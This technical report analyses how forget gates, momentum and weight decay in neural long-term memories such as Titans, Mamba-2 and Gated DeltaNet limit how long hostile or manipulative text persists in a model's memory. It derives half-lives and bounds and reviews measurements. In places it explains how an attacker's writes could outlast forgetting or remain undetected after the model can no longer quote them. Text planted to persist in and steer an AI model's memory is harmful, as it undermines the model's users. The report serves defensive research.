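# Forgetting gates and weight decay as limits on drift in neural long-term memory

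## How a neural memory writes, keeps and forgets

A neural long-term memory is a part of a language model whose weights change while the model is in use. Training sets the weights of an ordinary language model, and reading a document doesn't change them. Such a model keeps information from earlier pages only in its context, a stored record of the text. It reads that record through attention, which compares each new token (a word or a piece of one) with every earlier token. Attention is accurate, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A neural long-term memory replaces or supplements the record with a matrix or small network of fixed size. Each token changes the memory's weights slightly, and the model reads from the changed weights when it processes later tokens.

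The idea goes back to the "fast weight" programs that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1992. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) implements it with three mechanisms. Surprising input changes the memory more, momentum carries the effect of a surprise over to later tokens, and a forget gate shrinks what the memory already holds.

The forget gate makes these memories interesting to anyone worried about manipulation, because later text might shrink the effect of strange or hostile text and let the model drift back to normal. The equations support only part of this hope.

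### Two loops of learning

Such a model learns in two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets how the memory will learn. It adjusts everything that later stays fixed: the attention layers, the two matrices that turn a token into a key and a value, and the small functions that compute the gate, the momentum and the step size from a token. The inner loop runs whenever the model processes tokens, both during training and afterwards. For each token, it takes one gradient step on the memory's weights only.

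Training fixes the function that computes the gate, but the gate's value is recomputed for every token and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The amount the memory forgets can therefore still change from token to token after training.

The phrase "weight decay" also has two meanings here. Behrouz and colleagues trained their models with the optimiser's weight decay set to 0.1, a common setting, which shrinks the ordinary weights only during training. The decay inside the memory is the forget gate, which operates whenever the model processes text, and the 0.1 setting doesn't describe how it behaves. They trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so the outer training loop had no direct way to correct a gate that keeps a write for 100,000 tokens.

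### The Titans rule, term by term

From each token xₜ the model computes a key and a value with two trained matrices:

kₜ = xₜW_K,  vₜ = xₜW_V

The memory M should return the value when given the key. The loss is the squared distance between what it returns and what it should return:

ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Surprise is the gradient of this loss, ∇ℓ, taken with respect to the memory's weights. It gives the direction in which a change of weights would raise the error fastest, and how steeply. The simplest memory steps the other way, by an amount that the step size θ sets:

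Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

When the memory is a matrix, the gradient is 2(Mₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ, that is, the error multiplied by the key. An error four times as large gives a write four times as large, and nothing in the formula caps it. (An appendix to the Titans paper puts ½ in front of the loss, which removes the 2. The examples below do the same; doubling θ makes up the difference.)

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, a post for a general audience, illustrate surprise with a memory that is summarising a financial report when a picture of a banana peel appears. The gradient is large, so the picture gets priority for what they call "permanent storage". "Permanent" is too strong for a memory with a forget gate, but the example shows that the memory is meant to store unusual items strongly. It also shows that surprise depends on what the memory currently holds. A banana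 peel in a fruit catalogue would cause little surprise, as would a false claim on its tenth repetition, once the memory returns it correctly.

A gradient on its own has a weakness, which momentum addresses. After one very surprising token the gradient can fall quickly, and the tokens that explain the surprise then leave little trace. The Titans rule therefore keeps a running total S, in which η sets the share of earlier surprise that carries over:

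Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

The memory drops the earlier surprise when η is near 0, which is useful when the subject changes, and carries all of it forward when η is near 1.

The forget gate α completes the rule:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

At α = 0 the gate keeps all of the old memory, and at α = 1 it erases all of it. This is ordinary weight decay. If a penalty of (λ/2)‖M‖² is added to the loss, one gradient step of size θ subtracts an extra θλM from the memory, so α = θλ. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats the gates of most recent designs as penalties of this family and uses the term "retention gate" instead. The gate has no information about where anything in the memory came from, so an α of 0.1 removes a tenth of a planted instruction and a tenth of the user's name.

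### One update by hand

This example uses illustrative numbers and a memory with two weights, M = (1, 2), that stores single numbers as values. The key (1, 0) returns 1 and the key (0, 1) returns 2. Earlier tokens have left a momentum of S = (0, 0.6). The next token has key (1, 0) and value 5, and the trained functions give θ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

1. The memory returns 1 for this key, so the error is 1 − 5 = −4.
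2. The surprise is the error times the key: (−4, 0).
3. The new momentum is 0.5 × (0, 0.6) − 0.5 × (−4, 0) = (2, 0.3).
4. The gate shrinks the old memory to 0.9 × (1, 2) = (0.9, 1.8).
5. The sum is the new memory: (2.9, 2.1).

The key (1, 0) now returns 2.9, a little less than halfway from 1 to 5. The second weight also rose, from 2 to 2.1, even though this token doesn't involve it, because the gate subtracted 0.2 and leftover momentum added 0.3.

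Suppose the next token has the same key and the value 2.9, exactly what the memory returns, so its surprise is zero. With the same settings, the gate cuts the memory to (2.61, 1.89) and momentum adds (1, 0.15), giving (3.61, 2.04). The earlier, surprising token's effect kept growing after that token had passed, and momentum added more to the first component than the gate removed. A prediction based on α alone would have put that component at 2.61.

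Full erasure also leaves traces of earlier text (derived here). If the gate had been at α = 1 for the first token, the memory would have become (2, 0.3), whereas a memory with no past would have become (2.5, 0). The 0.3 is old momentum, which α does not affect. The first component is 2 instead of 2.5 because the error was computed from the old memory, before the erasure. Behrouz and colleagues point out this second effect in a footnote: in Mamba-2, a related design, full erasure makes the next token count as the first ever seen, while Titans still measures surprise against the previous memory.

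### What the gate shrinks towards

Leaving momentum aside, the rule unrolls into a sum over everything the memory has read:

Mₜ = R(0,t)M₀ − Σᵢ R(i,t)θᵢ∇ℓᵢ

Here M₀ is the memory before the first token, and R(i,t) is the retention, the product of the factors (1 − α) after token i, up to token t. At α = 0.1, about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of a write remains after ten tokens. The half-life is the number of tokens it takes for R to fall to one half.

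The gate also shrinks M₀, the first term in the sum. Forgetting therefore pulls the memory towards zero, which is the trained starting point only if the memory starts empty. If training has left something useful in M₀, a strong gate erases it along with the hostile write. Losing that trained content is itself drift, because drift is change relative to the model as trained. This follows from the equation, though Behrouz and colleagues do not discuss it in these terms.

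An input can also influence the memory beyond what remains of its own write, because each gradient in the sum depends on what the memory held at the time. In one Titans variant, memory as a context, this dependence forms a loop. The model reads from the memory, uses attention to combine the result with the current stretch of text, and writes the output of attention back into the memory. An early write can therefore shape later writes while the gate is shrinking the original (derived here).

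### Related designs

A memory can lose old content through a gate, which shrinks everything at once, or through overwriting, which replaces only what the memory holds under the current key. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical walkthrough by the makers of a system for running large models, gives the example of a text that says Zhang San lives in Beijing and later that he has moved to Shanghai. A memory that only adds will return a blend of the two cities. A memory with the delta rule first reads what it holds for that key, then writes the difference between the new value and the old one, so Shanghai replaces Beijing fully or partly, depending on the write strength β. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, note that the delta rule is identical to one gradient step on a least-squares loss. DeltaNet and the simplest gradient-based memories therefore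 behave alike.

The table compares five designs. Throughout, α is the fraction removed, although published versions often use it for the fraction kept. The last two columns show results for a matrix memory that holds the number 1 under each of two unrelated keys before a token writes 4 under one of them, with α = 0.1, β = θ = 0.5 and no earlier momentum. These settings are illustrative, and the results were derived for this report.

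| Design | Forgetting and writing | Rule | Key that receives 4 returns | Other key returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | gate, additive write | Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| DeltaNet | overwrites by key, no gate | Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | gate, overwrites by key | Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | 2.45 | 0.9 |
| TTT layers ("test-time training") | gradient write, no gate | Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ | 2.5 | 1 |
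| Titans | gradient write, momentum, gate | Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, with Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The small gap between 2.45 and 2.4 exists because Gated DeltaNet computes the error after applying the gate, while Titans computes it before. Behrouz and colleagues call the two rules equivalent when momentum is zero, but this is only approximately true.

The last column matters most for unusual input. Without a gate, a write stays until a later token uses a similar key, and an unusual input may well have a key that ordinary text seldom comes near. In practice such a write still degrades over time, because keys are rarely at exact right angles. SGLang explains that a memory with 128-dimensional keys has room for only 128 directions that do not interfere. Beyond that number, writes interfere with one another. This interference corrupts old content in an ungated memory, but it is a poor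 limit on drift to rely on.

### Gated memories in current large models

The Titans experiments stopped at 760 million parameters. Much larger models use the matrix designs, without momentum. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use Gated DeltaNet and the rest use full attention. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens, built on Kimi Delta Attention. That design is Gated DeltaNet with a finer gate. It has one gate value per channel (each dimension of the key) instead of one per head, according to *FG²-GDN* (2026).

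Later research has kept the gate and refined the parts around it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three gated memories in otherwise identical models of 31.6 billion parameters.

Kimi K3's memory is far larger than the two-weight example. According to SGLang's description, 69 of its 93 layers hold such a memory, each with 96 heads, and each head keeps a 128 by 128 matrix. In total, the model stores about 109 million numbers, whether it has read ten tokens or a million, and uses about 850,000 separate gate values for every token (both totals calculated here). K3 has no single forgetting rate, since some channels can keep a write long after others have lost it.

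K3's gate also has a bound on how much it can forget at one step. Every step must keep more than e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, of each channel, so α as used here can never exceed about 0.993. The engineers added the bound to keep the arithmetic in a range that the hardware handles well. It is easy to misread as a gate floor, which would do the opposite by setting a minimum α and forcing some forgetting at every token.

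The other 24 layers of K3 use full attention, and their record of the context only grows. These layers can still attend to a hostile paragraph that has faded from all 69 memories, as long as it remains in the context, regardless of how the forget gate is set.

Drift is less of a problem between conversations, because SGLang gives each request its own working copy of the memory. Requests that begin with the same text can start from a shared saved state, but SGLang copies that state before anything changes it, so one user's text does not enter another user's session through the shared state.

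### What the gate is for

Behrouz and colleagues introduce the gate as a way to manage the memory's limited capacity over very long sequences by dropping information that is no longer needed, and the later post gives the same reason. In the Titans tests, removing the gate hurt performance more than removing any other component, on measures of language modelling, reasoning and long-context recall. None of those measures concerns manipulation. *It's All Connected*, by the same group, names a different loss function, rather than the gate, as the remedy for outliers, and uses it in a variant called Yaad.

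The outer loop trains the gate to keep whatever helps predict the text that follows, though the gate could still limit drift as a side effect. If a manipulative passage sets the tone for the next fifty pages, remembering it helps predict them, so training favors keeping it.

### Fading and bounded total drift

Limiting drift can mean that the influence of one input fades, or that the total drift from many inputs is bounded. A memory can have the second property without the first, so a limit on how far it can go wrong does not mean it will recover from an error.

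Take a memory that holds a single number h and updates it by averaging:

hₜ = (1 − αₜ)hₜ₋₁ + αₜvₜ

Wang and colleagues give this form for HGRN, an early gated design that applies it to each number in a vector. Suppose h starts at 0 and all values lie between −1 and 1. Each new h is a weighted average of the old h and the new value, so h always stays in that range and its total drift is bounded, whatever the inputs and however many there are. Now suppose one hostile token has the value 1 and sets the gate to 1, and the next million tokens set the gate to 0. After those million tokens, h is still exactly 1, which is the largest drift the bound allows, and the single hostile token caused all of it. A gate of exactly 0 is an idealisation, but a gate of one millionth would still leave 37 per cent of the write in place (derived here, with illustrative numbers).

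Conversely, a memory can grow without limit even though every write in it eventually fades to nothing. Suppose each token adds 1 to a memory whose gate weakens as the text goes on, with αₜ = 1/t. After t tokens, the first write has shrunk to 1/t of its original size, but the memory's total is (t + 1)/2. After 1,000 tokens, the first write is down to 0.001 and the total is 500.5 (derived here).

If the forgetting gate α is constant and above zero, every write fades at a steady rate. If the size of each write is also limited, the accumulated writes can never exceed the largest write divided by α. With α = 0.01, that limit is a hundred times the largest write, and someone who keeps writing in the same direction can approach it.

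## Calculating how long one input stays in the memory

Without momentum, the share of a write that survives depends only on the gates that come after it. For a write made at token i, the retention at token t is

R(i,t) = (1 − αᵢ₊₁)(1 − αᵢ₊₂) ⋯ (1 − αₜ)

The product excludes αᵢ, the gate at the step of the write itself, because the rule shrinks the old memory before adding the new write. A token that triggers strong forgetting therefore clears away earlier content without shrinking its own write.

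To suit parallel hardware, Behrouz and colleagues compute the unrolled sum in chunks, which are blocks of tokens processed together. The model measures every surprise in a chunk against the memory as it stood when the chunk began, so a repeated phrase stays equally surprising until the chunk ends. This changes the size of the writes to memory but not how long they are retained. Suppose each repetition corrects a tenth of the current error and the gates are negligible. Processed token by token, ten repetitions correct 65 per cent of the original error. Inside one chunk, they correct all of it, and twenty would overshoot by the full original error (derived here).

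### From a gate value to a half-life

If the forgetting gate α is constant, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of what an input wrote to the memory remains after n tokens. The half-life is ln 2 / −ln(1 − α) tokens, or about 0.693/α when α is small.

| α | Half-life in tokens | Tokens until 1% remains | Remaining after 4,000 tokens | Remaining after 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 458 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
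| 0.001 | 693 | 4,600 | 1.8% | almost nothing |
| 0.0001 | 6,930 | 46,000 | 67% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 69,300 | 460,500 | 96% | 37% |

A gate of 0.00001 hardly differs from a gate of 0 over 4,000 tokens, the length of the Titans training sequences. Over a million tokens, however, it erases nearly all of a write, while a gate of 0 erases none.

Some papers report a timescale instead of a half-life. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) defines the timescale as the number of tokens after which 1/e (about 37 per cent) of a write remains. Multiplying it by 0.693 gives the half-life.

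Real gates vary from token to token, and logarithms make the retention easier to calculate. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a forget gate to ordinary attention and keeps a running sum of the logarithm of the fraction kept. Subtracting the sum at an earlier position from the sum at a later one gives the logarithm of the retention between them. Recording this running sum for each gate is therefore enough to calculate the retention between any two tokens, without storing a value for every pair.

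Retention calculated from an average gate can be too high or too low (derived here). Averaging α over time can only make it too high, because a constant gate keeps more than any varying gate with the same average. Averaging over channels can make it far too low. For example, two channels with gates of 0.1 and 0.00001 have an average gate of about 0.05, which suggests a half-life of 14 tokens. But if a write puts equal amounts in each channel, almost half of it is still there after 1,000 tokens, all in the channel with the smaller gate.

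### Always forgetting, never finished

Part of a write can remain in memory forever even if the gate stays above zero at every token. The logarithm of R is the sum of ln(1 − α) over the later tokens, so R falls to zero only if that sum goes to minus infinity. For gates up to one half, −ln(1 − α) lies between α and 1.39α, so the sum diverges exactly when the sum of the gates does. Unless a later gate is exactly 1, which erases the write in one step, the write disappears completely only if the later gates add up to infinity.

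Suppose αₖ = 1/k² for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Step k then keeps a fraction (k − 1)(k + 1)/k² of the write. When these fractions are multiplied, most factors cancel, and the fraction left after step n is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 55 per cent at n = 10 and 50.5 per cent at n = 100. Every gate removes some of the write, but the gates sum to only 0.645, and half of the write is never removed.

Common gate functions allow the fraction removed to shrink roughly like 1/k², though nobody would design a gate to do this. Lin and colleagues compute the fraction kept with a sigmoid, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the fraction removed, α, is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. If α is the sigmoid of −20, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the half-life is about 336 million tokens. A program that stores the fraction kept as a 32-bit floating-point number would round it to exactly 1, and forgetting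 would stop (derived here).

A gate that can approach 0 therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a write will fade. If the gate never falls below a minimum α_min, at most (1 − α_min)ⁿ of a write remains after n tokens, whatever the text. Titans has no such minimum, though a designer could build one into the gate function.

Weight decay similarly limits how long information lasts in ordinary training. In the simple model that *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) analyses, it erases a trace of the starting weights at a pace set by the decay strength times the sum of the step sizes, not by the number of steps. In the memory described in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), the fraction removed at each token is the step size times a separate decay coefficient, so text that the model barely writes to memory also erases little of what came before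 it. A long passage of such text after a hostile one may therefore do little to remove the hostile passage from memory (derived here).

Some slow fading is deliberate. Cao argues that a model's channels should have timescales ranging from one token to the length of the text read so far, and lengthens them as the text grows. The slowest channel then has an α of roughly 1/t at token t. These α values sum to infinity, so writes still fade, but a write made at token i takes another i tokens to halve. A write made at token 1,000 halves by token 2,000, while one made at token 500,000 takes until token 1,000,000 (derived here).

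### How momentum stretches a single write

With momentum, a surprise enters the memory again at each later step, a little weaker each time. If α and η are constant, the coefficient of the original write after n more tokens is

[(1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹ − ηⁿ⁺¹] / [(1 − α) − η]

leaving aside the write's effect on later surprises. With illustrative settings of α = 0.001 and η = 0.9, the write grows to 9.6 times its initial size over 44 tokens. It then shrinks, and returns to its initial size after about 2,300 tokens. A write without momentum would be down to a tenth by then (derived here).

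In the long run, the slower of the two decays determines how quickly an input's influence fades. At α = 0.2, the gate alone gives a half-life of about 3 tokens, but with η = 0.9 the influence eventually halves only every 6.6 tokens. A stronger gate can't shorten this long-run half-life. At η = 1, a single surprise never stops entering the memory, and its effect rises towards 1/α times its initial size and stays there. Behrouz and colleagues describe η near 1 as the right setting for a token closely related to the ones just before it.

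*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* derives a limit for chunks where momentum and retention are both close to 1, which its parameterisation encourages for long-range memory. One token's gradient can then enter the memory once at every remaining step of the chunk. With a maximum step size of 0.01 and chunks of 512 tokens, the total weight on that gradient is at most 0.01 × 512 = 5.12. This limits only the weight, so the gradient itself can still be any size.

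### Bounding the total

According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), Gers and colleagues introduced the forget gate in 2000 to keep the state of a recurrent network's memory cells from growing without bound.

The limit for a constant gate, the largest write divided by α, carries over to a varying gate with a floor. If no write is larger than G and no gate is below α_min, the writes contribute at most G, (1 − α_min)G, (1 − α_min)²G and so on, counting back from the latest. However long the text, they add up to less than

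G/α_min

Momentum can enlarge each addition to G/(1 − η_max), where η_max is the largest momentum the model allows, so the limit becomes G/(α_min(1 − η_max)). With illustrative values of G = 0.01, α_min = 0.001 and η_max = 0.9, the accumulated writes stay below 10 without momentum and below 100 with it. These limits don't include what remains of the starting memory M₀.

The bound without momentum is a special case of a published result. *Universal discrete-time reservoir computers with stochastic inputs and linear readouts* (2017) studies recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the final readout. For states that follow xₜ = p(zₜ)xₜ₋₁ + q(zₜ), where z is the input, it proves that the state never exceeds K₂/(1 − K₁) if K₁ < 1. Here K₁ is the largest norm of p over all permitted inputs, and K₂ is the largest norm of q. Substituting (1 − α) for p and the write for q gives G/α_min. The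 condition K₁ < 1 is then the same as the gate floor, and it covers every permitted input, including any that an attacker might choose.

Surprise has no cap, so it doesn't supply a G. A matrix memory offers a way round this. Moving the part of the gradient that depends on the memory into the first term gives, with the factor 2 that comes from the original Titans loss,

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁[(1 − αₜ)I − 2θₜkₜkₜᵀ] + 2θₜvₜkₜᵀ

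If keys have length 1 and θ is at most 1 − α, the bracket shrinks every matrix to at most (1 − α) of its size. G is then the largest value of 2θ‖v‖ (derived here). Behrouz and colleagues scale keys and queries to length 1 but mention no such step for values, which would need their own cap. This rearrangement doesn't work for a deep memory (a network of two or more layers), so G has to come from clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set length. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) notes that clipping gives this kind of bound directly in ordinary training. Some attention designs, such as the one in Racioppo's *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026), instead cap a token's influence by its age, regardless of its content.

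### When the bound is too loose

To interpret a bound of 10 or 100, we need to know how large a change alters behaviour. In a matrix memory, a change of size d shifts the output for a query of length 1 by at most d. If values have a length of about 1, a bound of 10 allows changes that could make the memory return any of its normal outputs, and many others. The bound would have to be well below 1 to restrict an attacker.

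The bound is loose partly because it assumes that every write has full size and points in the same direction. Under the illustrative settings, full-size writes in unrelated directions would typically add up to about 0.22, not 10. An attacker can align the writes by repeating one message, but then the message stops being surprising. With G = 0.01 (from θ = 0.005) and values of length 1, the memory returns at most 0.91 of the value however often the attacker repeats one key and value, because at that point the gate removes as much as each repetition adds (derived here).

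A sharper bound holds for all inputs to a matrix memory without momentum. Comparing squared sizes before and after each step shows that the memory's size stays below V√(θ_max/α_min) if it starts empty and 2θ never exceeds 1 − α, where V is the length of the longest value (derived here). The illustrative settings give 2.2, which is still uncomfortably large. Lowering α_min to 0.00001 raises the sharper bound to 22 and the simple bound to 1,000.

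The length of the attack also matters. At α = 0.001 without momentum, a 200-token passage can write at most 1.8 in total, and the gates shrink that total to 0.012 after another 5,000 tokens. This calculation treats the writes as fixed quantities that later gates shrink. But later surprises depend on what the memory holds, so a complete account has to follow the whole memory.

### Following the difference between two memories

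Imagine two copies of a memory. One has read a hostile passage and the other an innocent one, and from then on both read the same text. Let D be the difference between them. For a matrix memory with keys of length 1 and no momentum, subtracting one update from the other cancels the values:

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁[(1 − αₜ)I − 2θₜkₜkₜᵀ]

For queries at right angles to the current key, only the gate acts, and each token multiplies the difference between the two copies by 1 − α. Along the key, the factor is 1 − α − 2θ, because both copies are learning the same value. With α = 0.01 and θ = 0.1, the factors are 0.99 and 0.79. After ten tokens with the same key, about 90 per cent of the difference remains at right angles to the key and about 9 per cent remains along it. This calculation does not establish whether ordinary text has keys close to those of unusual input.

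If the step size θ exceeds 1 − α/2, each copy overshoots so far that the difference along the key flips sign and grows instead of shrinking.

This equation and the sharper bound together give a recovery time (derived here). With the illustrative settings, neither memory exceeds 2.24, so they differ by at most 4.5, whatever the passage contained. At a floor of 0.001, the difference falls below 0.01 after about 6,100 tokens of shared text. At a floor of 0.00001, the same calculation gives about 840,000 tokens, which is close to the million-token context of the largest current models.

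The subtraction assumes that both copies receive the same keys, values, gates and step sizes. That holds for the first memory layer in a model processing fixed text. Higher layers receive input that lower memories have altered, so their gates may differ between the two copies. If one copy's gate is 0.1 and the other's is 0, the two memories will differ even if they were identical just before. And if the model's output is fed back as input, the two copies may soon receive different text.

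*ParaTTT* (2026) makes the same subtraction for deep memories, again with shared keys, gates and learning rates. It proves that, under a stated condition, repeated parallel passes over one text form a contraction and converge on the result of token-by-token processing. This contraction doesn't establish that the memory forgets.

### Why deep memories are harder

For a deep memory the difference follows, to a close approximation while it is small,

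Dₜ ≈ [(1 − αₜ)I − θₜHₜ]Dₜ₋₁

where H is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. In a matrix memory the curvature is never negative. In a deep one it can be, as on a ridge, where two nearby points roll down opposite sides. In a direction with curvature −c the factor is 1 − α + θc, and the difference grows wherever θc exceeds α. With α = 0.001, θ = 0.01 and c = 0.5, it grows by 0.4 per cent a token and doubles in about 174 tokens, if the curvature lasts that long (derived here).

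A small difference in weights can become permanent even in the smallest deep memory, which has two weights, a and b, and returns ab times the key. Suppose the key and value are both 1 at every token, the forgetting gate α stays at 0.01, and θ = 0.05. If one copy starts at (0.01, 0.01) and another at (−0.01, −0.01), they settle within about 100 tokens at (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95). Both copies read the same text, but the difference between their weights grows to 95 times its initial size and stays there (derived here).

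In this example, both copies return the same answer for every key because the signs cancel. The distance between two memories' weights can therefore overstate how differently they behave. The signs may not cancel in a memory with a less symmetric activation function. The same two-weight model appears in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, where weight decay erases the imbalance a² − b² between the weights. The forgetting gate also erases this imbalance, but it does not change the sign.

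With momentum, constant settings and one direction of curvature, the difference shrinks only if θc stays below α(1 − η), so at η = 0.9 the gate can offset only a tenth as much negative curvature as it could without momentum (derived here). When keys change from token to token, meeting this condition at every token doesn't guarantee that the difference shrinks, because a sequence of different steps with momentum can make it grow even if each step would shrink it when repeated.

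*Train faster, generalize better* gives a general condition for contraction in ordinary training without momentum. It compares two runs on data sets that differ in one example. If the paper's β is the largest curvature of either sign, then in the notation used here, one step with decay multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − α + θβ. The distance is certain to shrink if α exceeds θβ. This test is far too strict for a matrix memory. With α = 0.001, θ = 0.01 and β = 2, it allows the distance to grow by 1.9 per cent a token, while the exact equation shows that the distance shrinks by at least 0.1 per cent.

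The experiments in the same paper are consistent with this. Across several image and language networks, the distance between the two runs grew more slowly than linearly with time, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. However, it grew significantly faster when the differing example came at the first step. These networks were in ordinary training, so the results are at most suggestive for a memory that reads hostile text at the start of a document.

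### Older results on fading memory

Recurrent network theory uses a standard definition of fading memory, given by Boyd and Chua in 1985. Roughly, a system has fading memory if two input histories that agree in the recent past lead to nearly the same output, even if they differ in the distant past. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) shows that, for bounded inputs, a system's having fading memory implies nothing about how quickly it forgets.

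Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, distinguish several related notions that researchers had often used interchangeably. The one most relevant to manipulation is input forgetting, which means that two different pasts followed by the same input lead to states that converge. State forgetting requires this convergence from any two starting states, including states that no past input could have produced.

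They also distinguish convergence from convergence at a uniform speed. Their example takes the map x → x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and joins the ends into a circle, so that 0 and 1 become one resting point. Every point converges to it, but a point just below 1 first travels round the circle. A point that starts 10⁻⁶ below 1 needs 20 steps to pass 0.5, and one that starts 10⁻¹² below needs 40 (step counts derived here). No fixed number of steps is enough for every starting point. If a memory forgets non-uniformly like this, every attack eventually fades, but an attacker can still choose one that outlasts any given deadline.

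Contraction at a fixed rate for every input rules this out. For a classical recurrent network, *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) gives a test: the norm of the recurrent weight matrix times the steepest slope of the activation function must be below 1. For the reservoir systems above, K₁ < 1 guarantees both the bound on the state and exponential fading. Ortega and Rossmannek show that, under certain compactness assumptions, states can converge without contraction. A deep memory that fails these tests may therefore still forget, but showing that it does requires another proof or a measurement.

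### Conditions for a guarantee

A limit on how far and how long any input can shift a neural memory needs four conditions:

- The gate has a floor above zero that no input can override. The floor also has to be high enough: at 0.00001 the half-life is 69,300 tokens, longer than many documents.
- Every write has a maximum size. In a matrix memory, length-1 keys, capped values and a limited step size are enough, while a deep memory needs clipped gradients.
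- Momentum has a maximum below 1. If that maximum is 0.99, it multiplies the bound on accumulated writes by 100.
- Differences between two copies contract at a fixed rate on every text. A matrix memory without momentum meets this condition if it has a gate floor, length-1 keys and θ no larger than 1 − α. For a deep memory the first three conditions don't imply it, as the two-weight example shows.

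## Checking whether trained gates forget in practice

A forget gate can take any value between 0 and 1, and training determines which values it takes. Published measurements range from a half-life of under two tokens to an implied half-life of nearly two million. Much of that difference seems to come from what each training task rewarded.

### Mamba-2 heads that keep almost everything

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct measurement in a language model. They examined released versions of Mamba-2 (the matrix memory with a gate and additive writes) and a few related designs such as RWKV-6. For individual heads of Mamba-2, they calculated how much of the first token is retained by multiplying together the fractions of the memory kept at successive tokens.

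They plotted this retention for eight heads in layer 38 of a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters. After about 8,000 tokens, three of the eight still retained more than 0.997 of the first token, and Chen and colleagues observed similar heads in other layers. The average gate in such a head is at most about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. If that rate continued, the half-life would be about 1.9 million tokens, and 69 per cent of a write would remain after a million (derived here). The bound on accumulated writes, the largest write divided by α, would be 2.7 million times the largest write, which is too large to be a practical limit.

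The curve stops at 8,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether that condition holds on longer text. Forgetting might speed up there, or it might slow further and never be complete.

Mamba-2 can easily produce gates this small. The model computes a positive number, Δ, from each token and uses it to scale both the write and the forgetting. The fraction kept is exp(−Δa), where a is a positive constant learned for each head. Text that the model barely writes to memory therefore also erases little, as in the design described earlier with a separate decay coefficient.

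Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model could use what it kept. In the passkey task, a five-digit number appears somewhere in repetitive filler text, and the model has to repeat it after reading the text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens their accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number was near the end of the text. That pattern is odd for a memory with a forget gate, because if old text faded at a steady rate, the model would lose old numbers but still find recent ones.

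### How a memory can keep content and fail to return it

When a query q looks up the value stored under key kₛ, a matrix memory with additive writes returns

R(s,t)(q·kₛ)vₛ + Σ R(i,t)(q·kᵢ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over every other token i. The first term is the stored value, scaled by its retention. The sum is interference from everything else in the memory, and it vanishes only if the query is at right angles to all the other keys. Keys in Mamba-2 have 128 dimensions, so the limit of 128 non-interfering directions applies here too.

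If all writes have the same size, retention is close to 1, and keys and values point in random directions, the interference from n other tokens is typically √(n/128) times as large as the stored value. It is as large as the value at 128 tokens and eight times as large at about 8,000 (derived here). Mamba-2 does much better in practice, partly because it can write filler weakly, but the interference still grows as long as the gate removes too little. Consistent with this, forcing the model to forget more, without retraining it, reduced the failure on long texts.

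The failed lookup therefore doesn't show that the memory has lost the number. Claims that these memories forget too much call for the same caution. He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, argue that information from distant tokens inevitably decays in a fixed-size memory, and they add attention layers to restore access to it. They aim to fix poor retrieval, which both fast and slow forgetting can cause.

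The difference matters for manipulation because a hostile sentence that the model can no longer quote may still be in the memory at nearly full strength, adding to the result of every lookup with a similar key. A test of whether the model can repeat the sentence would wrongly count it as gone.

### Why more training weakened the gate

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to the size of the memory. If the memory is large enough to hold a whole training sequence without much interference, the model can predict the text well without removing anything. Raising the gate would then not reduce the training loss, and training may lower the gate instead, since old content is sometimes useful.

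Their first evidence comes from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 that they trained from scratch on 512-token sequences and tested on the passkey task during training. Early checkpoints could find the number in texts longer than 512 tokens. As training went on, accuracy rose within 512 tokens and fell beyond that length. Anyone checking a gate should therefore use the final model, because an earlier checkpoint may have forgotten more.

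The second piece of evidence varies both the size of the memory and the length of the training sequences. Chen and colleagues fed each trained model prompts of one million tokens and averaged its loss over 128 of them. If the loss ever rose above twice its maximum within the training length, they judged that the model had not learned to forget. For each memory size they found a shortest training length that passed. With N for the memory's size in millions of numbers, and T for the training length in thousands of tokens, their fitted line is

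T = 5.172N − 4.469

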